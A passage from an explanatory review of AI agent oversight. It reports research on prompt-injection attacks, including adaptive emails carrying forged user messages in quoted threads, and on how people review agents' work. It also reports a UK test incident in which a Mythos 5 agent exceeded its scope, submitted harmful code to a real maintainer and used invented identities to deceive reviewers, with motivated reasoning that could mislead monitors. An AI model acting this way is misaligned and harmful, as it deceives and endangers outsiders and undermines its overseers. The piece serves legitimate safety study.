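| Disguised information | 20% | 33% | Asked the user |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% | Asked the user |
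| Extra item in the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Bait and switch | 70% | 92% | Avoided it |
| False claims about other buyers | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person can move it by nine points. The drop from 100% to 91% came from a single participant.

Much of the overall gain probably came from Operator itself. In the 11 patterns that it had avoided without help, people supervising it had little to catch, and they avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on average. In the five where it had stopped to ask, leaving the decision to the person, the average was 54%. That is better than the 33% people managed alone on the same five, but people still often accepted the bad option even when the agent asked them.

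Many people who avoided the dark pattern did so by stopping the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. The study counted this as a success whether or not they had noticed the dark pattern. In real life, stopping would have protected them but left them without their groceries. Stopping had little downside in the study because nobody needed the goods.

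Supervising the agent had drawbacks that the avoidance rates don't measure. Tang's team found that people looked only at what the agent was doing and missed the rest of the page, which the team calls attentional tunnelling. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the rubbish bags Operator had chosen, but later went back to the site and realised they might be too small.

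People reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks where they supervised an agent, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. With 176 tasks in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Also, when an agent avoids a dark pattern, its supervisor has less to notice. The participants' own accounts are better evidence of tunnelling than these figures.

The mental load came partly from the screen, which showed the agent's written plan on one side and its browser on the other, as many agent products do. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the display changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but could not tell. Working out the agent's reasons leaves users with less attention for reading the page.

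Tang and colleagues suggest that a confirmation should show which parts of the page the agent read, which options it considered and which warning signs it found. They also propose marking these on the web page so the user doesn't have to look in two places. They did not test either idea in their experiment. An agent that had overlooked a ticked box could not mark it for the user, though a list of what the agent had read might help the user notice the omission.

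### Why filters may never catch every injection

A common defence against injection is a classifier, a model that scans incoming text for planted instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) argues that this defence rests on a misunderstanding of the problem, because whether an agent should act on a request depends on what its user has authorised, which the text of the request does not establish.

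One example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if she has, but the same email is an attack if she hasn't. A filter that treats all such emails alike will either block some genuine refunds or let some fraudulent ones through.

If a genuine request and an attack look exactly the same to the agent, it must act with the same probability, *q*, in both cases. The attack then succeeds with probability *q*, and the agent blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *q*. These two error rates always add up to 1, so the agent can't reduce one without raising the other unless it has more information.

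To test existing classifiers, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian made 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed authority, for instance by saying that company policy already allowed the assistant to reply. The other only said that an automatic reply would be fine. Neither contained common injection phrases such as "ignore all instructions".

They ran two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen email from the suspicious group as more suspicious than one from the neutral group. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

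Meta trained the classifiers to find a different kind of attack, so these results are weaker evidence against them than they appear. A classifier trained on false claims of authority would probably do better on this set, but it still couldn't distinguish a false claim from a true one with the same wording, which is the difficulty the argument is about.

Training the agent itself to resist injection didn't solve the problem either. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with SecAlign, a version trained this way. When the user had asked only for a summary of her email, the original model sent an unauthorised reply to 54% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign to 88%. The rates for neutral emails were nearly as high, at 50% and 85%. Because the false claims of authority made little difference, the experiment is better evidence that these models do more than the user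 asked than that such claims deceive them.

Attacks that adapted were the most successful. An attacking model wrote an email, learned why it had failed and tried again, with up to 15 attempts in each of three separate runs. Against an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original, untuned emails.

The successful emails most often contained a forged message from the user inside a quoted thread. The assistant had identified the original email as an injection, but it treated the forged quotation as the user's own words. Without further tuning, the same emails also worked 63% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 93% against Gemini 3 Pro.

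The paper's title overstates what its proof shows. The proof shows what follows if two situations look identical to the agent, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show such pairs will always exist. The agent could tell some situations apart by verifying an email's sender with a cryptographic signature, checking a company database to see whether a refund has been approved, or asking the user.

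Asking the user works best against a message forged in her name, because she knows what she wrote. It helps less with the travel refund, since she may not know any better than the agent whether the head of department approved it. The agent also has to ask about the claim itself, for example "Did you tell me on Tuesday to send the contract?" If it only asks "Send this email?", she may well say yes even though she never gave the instruction.

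Users can also set limits in advance. In another test, a colleague's email asked for a task the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and for a message to someone outside the company, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed her approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Yang's team got a similar improvement in coding tasks by stating the limits of a request.

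OpenAI has a strong interest in solving prompt injection, but it wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It expects to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### The Trajectory Labs tests

Results from July 2026 look much more encouraging. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The company ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model and mode. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

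| Model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | Auto-review, an automated check | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | Full Access, without that check | 19.03% |

These figures are better evidence that Claude itself resists injection than that auto mode reduces the risk, although Anthropic presents them as evidence for auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against Claude, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's check had more attacks to stop, and it cut the number that succeeded by about two thirds.

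The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI has two limitations. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the protections that the companies build into their browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and that version might score differently.

A fixed set of attacks also cannot measure how well a system resists an attacker who adapts to it. Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ran them unchanged on the newer ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's assistant would have looked almost as safe on a fixed set, since attacks succeeded 0.67% of the time before the attacker started revising them.

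Research by the AI security company Gray Swan suggests that how well an attack works on other models depends on which model it first beat. The company reran 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. If the newest Claude models are harder to fool than Opus 4.7, attacks tuned on Opus 4.7 could fail against them even if better attacks exist.

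Repeating each scenario ten times helps measure chance variation but doesn't add new kinds of attack. Even with no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, the true attack success rate could still be up to about 4%, by the same calculation applied earlier to Magentic-UI's 24 scenarios.

The Trajectory Labs results are still useful, because many real attackers will copy an attack that worked elsewhere, and the newest models seem very good at resisting copied attacks. The results also don't contradict those of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who attacked an older model with no separate check. Auto mode's check doesn't receive the contents of emails or web pages, so a forged message from the user should not be able to directly affect its decision. But it doesn't receive a genuine approval sent by email either, so it may block an action that the approval permits.

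### Meta's Rule of Two and an email assistant

If nobody can reliably detect injections, a developer can instead limit what a hijacked agent is able to do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- **A:** the agent processes material that an attacker could have written.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

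An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three and can't be split into fresh sessions, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them.

Meta's Rule of Two draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's third property is broader because it includes any change the agent can make, so the rule also covers an injection that deletes an inbox without leaking any data.

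An email assistant might read new messages, search old ones for context and send replies. A spam message could instruct it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Its developer could block this attack by removing any one of those three abilities.

An email assistant could be restricted to reading messages from people the user trusts. This would block most spam, but also the first email from a new client. A trusted friend could still forward a message containing a prompt injection, or an attacker could take over her account.

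Without B, the assistant would have no access to private data. That makes sense for a test system but not for a working email assistant, which has to read the user's private email.

Without C, the assistant could read everything and write drafts, but only a person could send them. Meta also allows it to send messages to trusted recipients by itself. Removing C is the practical choice for most users because they make one decision per outgoing email, at the point where the attack would do its damage, and can review the drafts together when convenient.

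She would need to see the recipient, the full text and any attachments. She could easily refuse a message to an unknown address with forty emails attached, but if a supplier wrote the injection, it would be harder to notice one confidential figure in an otherwise sensible reply to that supplier.

The developer also has to block less obvious ways for data to leak. An agent can leak data by opening a web address that contains it, because the site's owner can read the address. The agent sends no email, so the user sees no draft to approve. In its travel assistant example, Meta therefore bars the agent from visiting addresses it has constructed itself. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT, goes further and limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

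Human approval is the weakest way to satisfy the rule. Meta writes that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", which is true of an assistant that cannot send email. But an assistant whose user approves every draft without reading it has all three properties in practice. Meta itself says a compliant design can fail if users confirm actions blindly.

The rule also protects only against attacks. An assistant that reads only messages from trusted senders would comply with it even with full power to delete messages, but could still empty the inbox by mistake.

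## Checking an agent's finished work

Permission prompts and filters are meant to stop a bad action before it happens. A user can instead let the agent finish and then check what it did. This avoids interruptions and should cause less approval fatigue, because the user makes one decision at a convenient time. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) argues that checking afterward also suits how people use agents, which is to save effort by handing over tedious work.

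*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a result can be easier to judge than the steps that lead to it. For example, someone who can't read code can still see that an agent scheduled a meeting for the wrong day.

### Mistakes found too late

Patil's team said this argument holds only if the user can undo what the agent did or something limits the damage in advance. For example, software can keep a copy of an email before an agent deletes it, but a user who can't accept the risk of an agent sending an email by mistake has to withhold permission to send.

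According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an action can be fully reversed only if someone saved the earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a public post doesn't meet the last condition, because people may remember what they read. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use and put 115 in the least reversible class. These draft ratings may overstate reversibility. Sufi later reviewed 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and rated 67 as less reversible and 6 as more reversible.

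Delay makes an agent's actions harder to undo. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased what someone else had written since. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two were in separate paragraphs. When they overlapped, the merge did not go through, and the conflict still had to be resolved. Few agents offer even basic ways to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for reversing outside effects such as payments were rarer still.

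Even when a mistake is reversible, the user has to notice it first.

### The aquarium passes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. The first appears to use the same sessions in which twelve people tried Magentic-UI, since the tasks and some of the quotations match. This time, the researchers graded the results. The person and the agent together made errors in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

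In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although its heading was visible. Participants could edit plans and step in during the work, so these results don't measure final review alone. The study also had no group in which the agent worked unaided, so it can't show how many errors people prevented.

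The aquarium task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes if they visited four times. In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

An example with invented prices shows why the error is easy to miss. Suppose an adult ticket costs $35, the five-year-old's ticket costs $25, the two-year-old gets in free, and the family's passes cost $360 in total. The saving is:

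**4 × (2 × $35 + $25) − $360 = $20**

An agent that can't find the child's price might assume that children pay half the adult price, or $17.50:

**4 × (2 × $35 + $17.50) − $360 = −$10**

The agent would then report that the passes cost $10 more than day tickets, and the family would wrongly decide against them. Yet the process looks sensible, because the agent opened the aquarium's website, found the adult price and the cost of the passes, multiplied by four visits and subtracted. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong with it, and has to ask where the $17.50 came from.

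Sometimes the agent also needs a fact that only the user knows. The real aquarium charged Washington residents less, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. If residents paid $5 less for each of the three paid tickets, four visits would cost $60 less and the family would lose $40 by buying the passes. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently made the opposite assumption. That museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box to claim residency.

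### Three ways to display the agent's work

Participants found the agent's record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. They tested these on twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The participants imagined that they had come back to a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per answer |
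|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | A diagram of the agent's main actions | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart of the aquarium calculation would encourage this judgment, because every step in it would be sensible. A list of assumptions could include the half-price guess, which would give the reviewer something specific to question.

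The comparison between the displays is rough. Each display had its own three questions, and those for the specification may have been easier. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgments (9 versus 15 out of 23).

### Faster reviews, but just as many missed errors

For the last study, the researchers combined the specification with the agent's full record. Reviewers could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots, and symbols showed whether each requirement was met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of Magentic-UI's usual display. Half of the answers were wrong.

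| Measure | Usual display | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Here, people recognised errors about 41 seconds faster, a medium effect. When they missed an error, their average confidence rose from a level between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident to almost "quite confident", a large effect.

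Accuracy improved by two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers, because people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

These estimates are very uncertain because the study had only twelve participants. The interval for time is consistent with no effect, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The interval for accuracy is wide enough to include a large improvement, so the study doesn't rule out that the interface helps people find errors. The participants all worked for a large technology company and had used agents before. Many redid the task themselves in a browser, which may have evened out accuracy between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

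The checklist may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. One of the wrong answers gave the saving on passes to an art museum as $195 instead of $265. Green ticks beside a figure like that could easily reassure someone who was about to check it.

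### Silent flaws in a coding agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a flaw that the supplied checks did not detect. In the remaining two, a flaw made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but were warned that passing did not guarantee correct code.

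They fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws with usable results, or 39%. Their average confidence that these solutions met every requirement was 4.13 out of 5. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions that still contained the flaw.

Dissanayake's team reports that participants readily identified the visible failures but gives no detection rate. A rate would be hard to compare anyway, because participants couldn't submit a solution while the checks were failing. The paper also doesn't give separate confidence ratings for correct code and visible failures, so it is unclear whether participants were more confident in correct code than in silently flawed code.

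Inactivity doesn't explain most of the misses. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did something beyond running the required checks.

| Why the silent flaw remained | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| The participant's test exposed the flaw, but they didn't recognise it | 5 |
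| The participant recognised the flaw but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which cover 34 of the 43 failures, nothing the participant did produced evidence that could have exposed the flaw. For example, one task was to add up a gym member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The flawed code ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges. A test with a $40 charge and a cancelled $15 charge checks a real requirement, but it can't reveal the flaw because the code returns the correct total of $40. A $40 charge followed by a $40 refund would reveal it, because the code would still return $40 when the total should be zero.

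Another general check was asking the agent to "check the code." The agent might find a flaw, but the user learns little about what it examined or left out.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks were difficult. People fixed the billing flaw in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 attempts fixed a flaw that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Average confidence was 4.50 for billing and still 4.08 for the timetable.

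People had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed a silent flaw and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed one silent flaw and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. So asking reviewers whether they checked less than usual may be more useful than asking whether they are confident. Participants also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of that time probably went into fixing the flaw after finding it.

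The tasks were short, and the researchers chose the flaws. The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many errors people would miss in their own projects. The stakes were also low, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the work had been serious.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate a job because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because, if the computer weighs more factors and works faster than a person can, the operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable.

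Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge warned that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Similarly, a reviewer can rerun a supplied example and see it pass without thinking about what might be wrong.

She also noted that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. Similarly, the agent that guessed a child's ticket price hid a gap in its information by producing an answer that looked complete. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". If the agent had left out the total and noted that the child's price was missing, its answer would have been less convenient, but nobody would have mistaken it for a finished calculation.

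Another of her ironies is that when a machine does the work every day, operators lose the skills they need to take over from it. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent flaws and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so skill clearly mattered. But the experiment compared different people at one point in time, so it doesn't show that using agents erodes anyone's skill. Experience with agents made no detectable difference to how many flaws people fixed.

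Bainbridge doubted that the easiest display to use is always the best, because people may learn less from information they can absorb without thinking. The Microsoft interface is consistent with her suspicion, since it made reviewing faster but also made reviewers feel more confident when they missed errors.

Her paper also gives a reason to favour final review. She was mostly concerned with operators who must react quickly when something goes wrong, but she concluded that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". Someone reviewing a finished task can take as long as they like. But having enough time doesn't help much if the reviewer sees no reason to use it. In the coding experiment, participants decided for themselves when they were satisfied, and they still handed in most of the silent flaws.

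### What a reviewer needs

An agent can reach a correct answer by a faulty method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result was within the accepted range and the agent's work initially passed.

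The team found the problem only by reviewing the steps, because the answer was acceptable even though the method was invalid. With a different group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong result. This is the reverse of the aquarium example, where the process looked sensible but the answer was wrong.

Even experts can miss errors in an agent's work. When an agent analysed how flies walk, the lead researcher first plotted the movement of the left and right legs. These should alternate, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But an agent can shift every label by one video frame when it moves data between Python and MATLAB, because Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. The legs would still appear to alternate, so the plot would look plausible.

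Passi and Singh conclude that a reviewer needs four things: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a clear view of what it did, control over how it works, and the chance to intervene in time. They think companies concentrate on intervention because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. In one example they cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. The answer was the names of two cities, and few people would read that much to check it.

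They therefore want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility. Builders should let users click on part of an answer to see the steps behind it. Employers should give reviewers time, training and access to records, and decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its access or demand that it repeat the work. Without these measures, the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

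Fieldwork in one laboratory is good evidence of how such errors go unnoticed, but it can't show how common they are or whether the recommendations would reduce them. The Microsoft study tested something close to clickable answers, and people missed just as many errors with it. The proposals about time and authority may matter more, since a reviewer with a full workload has little reason to open the links.

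### Whether better tools can restore scrutiny

The two experiments tested particular tools, and others may work better. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that earlier proposals for checking AI output often improved error detection, speed or how much people liked the system. People could also be given less to read. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 records of web agents' work and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average task mattered for checking the answer. Their system, HANSEL, reopens the relevant pages with the agent's filters and search terms still in place, so the user can spot a wrong setting and change it.

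In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the time and effort needed for the tasks they completed correctly. Because this result leaves out the tasks they got wrong, it doesn't show that they caught more errors. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that a better display raised eight people's accuracy on questions about an agent's work from 80% to 93%. Those questions tested whether people could find out what the agent had done, which is necessary for noticing a mistake but doesn't guarantee it.

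Automatic tests can do more, because they can turn a silent flaw into a visible failure. A test with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would have caught the flaw in the billing code. But someone has to think of that test, or recognise a bad one if the agent writes it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what a correct result must satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as good as guessing, and they were equally confident about both. Plain-English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

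The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models probably write fewer bad ones. The remaining mistakes may be hard to spot, and people may look for them less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers, found that some already use test results as guarantees that code is correct.

A visible failure might also make people check later work more carefully, but the evidence is mixed. In the coding experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants did about as well on silent flaws after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

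Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 51% of the silent flaws in the second half, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks could expose the flaw, and they were better at recognising it, though they didn't check more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Outside an experiment, reviewers get this kind of feedback only if someone discovers the errors they missed.

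*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that checking should be part of the agent's work and that reviewing the finished output isn't enough. For example, an agent pricing aquarium passes could stop when it can't find the child's ticket price and ask the user whether to estimate it. The user would then know the price was missing before it affected a total, but would have to deal with the kind of interruption that final review is meant to avoid.

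## UK cyber tests in which agents targeted real people

The reviewers in those experiments knew that they were checking an agent's work. In July 2026, a student and a software developer had to judge a piece of harmful code without knowing that an agent had written it while taking part in a British government test. Between them, they kept the code out of the developer's software.

### What the institute disclosed

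The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether people could use them for cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a cyber range, a simulated network. AISI tested seven models on two ranges, for 122 runs in total, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to the company's model Mythos 5.

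| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Nine runs in 43 is therefore only a rough guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way without such help.

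AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The public can't get the models in this configuration. AISI hadn't told the agents what they were "prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

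Some agents received incorrect instructions that put the intended route to the data off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this error, the agent tried to attack the forbidden route anyway. (These are not the same ten runs as those with unsanctioned actions on the internet.) AISI doesn't think the error fully explains what happened, since some agents went outside the permitted scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task within it.

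In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that an open-source project was connected to its task. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent proposed a change containing harmful code, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that this or any other attempt caused real-world harm.

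Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That explains why an agent would attack something, but it is a weaker explanation of why this one attacked people outside the exercise and carried on after one of them had publicly exposed it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the magazine that similar behaviour in several companies' models suggests the problem is hard to train away.

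### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

AISI couldn't say in August how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. At one point the agent reasoned that GitHub, the site where developers share code, was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But it seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were characters in the exercise.

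AISI's researchers later tested what the agent would have done with better information (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They summarised the record of the run up to the point where the agent was about to submit the harmful code, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 then continued the task in a simulation. Separately, the researchers asked it whether the attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

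After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction helped a great deal, although with only 25 samples the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. Yue's agent had lost her instruction in a compaction, but Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even with the instruction in its summary. Järviniemi's team acknowledges that a limit written by the user at the start might influence the model more than one in a summary.

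The team calls Mythos 5's behaviour "motivated reasoning". The model often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use such assistants too. The researchers did not find the model giving equally bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was real.

A person or model that monitors an agent by reading its explanations could accept such reasons. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour in one of its own incidents, because the agent's reasoning made its actions look justified. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the check in Claude Code's auto mode. The explanations are still worth keeping, because AISI's researchers needed them to understand the incident.

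Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six exceeded 8%, and Anthropic's newest model in the test, Opus 5.5, never tried to.

Anthropic suggests that better training may explain the improvement in its later models, according to XenoSpectrum, but AISI can't rule out that those models recognised a test. If they did, their good behaviour would give little assurance about how they would act when they didn't suspect one. In only 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its alignment was being tested, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

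### Who noticed, who could refuse

Nobody approved the agents' actions as they happened. Several people later helped to uncover or stop the attack, but each had only part of what was needed.

| Person or team | What they could see | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation team | The record of every run, which nobody was checking live | Stop the runs |
| AISI's security team | Unusual traffic leaving a test system | Raise the alarm |
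| The student | The proposed code | Test it and warn others |
| The maintainer | The code, the warning and the agent's replies | Accept or refuse the change |

The security team's alarm came on the morning of 28 July, more than two days after the first unsanctioned action. It came from general network monitoring, which AISI had not designed to track the agents' actions. The evaluation team began reading the records within minutes and shut down every run within an hour. This response may not have affected the worst attempt, because according to XenoSpectrum, that run ended when the agent reached its limit on the amount of text it could process.

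The student was Sinan Can Demir, who studies computer science at the University of Texas at Dallas. In a Reuters report published by Carrier Management (2026), he says he was looking for projects to improve his portfolio after being rejected from more than 20 internships. He noticed the harmful code and posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, posted detailed replies claiming he was wrong. Demir told Reuters that these "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone".

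He settled the matter by running the code in his own sandbox and asking Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The sandbox was important because running the code on an unprotected computer could itself have done the damage. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of an outsider who was testing its code.

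Demir could not reject the change himself, but the maintainer eventually did so "for security reasons". Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it is unclear whether they would have spotted the problem without Demir's warning.

The maintainer's decision was harder than responding to most permission prompts because the party asking for approval was lying. It was easier in other ways. The maintainer had no deadline and had a warning from someone with evidence, while the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had only the text of a prompt.

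### The narrow margin and what AISI changed

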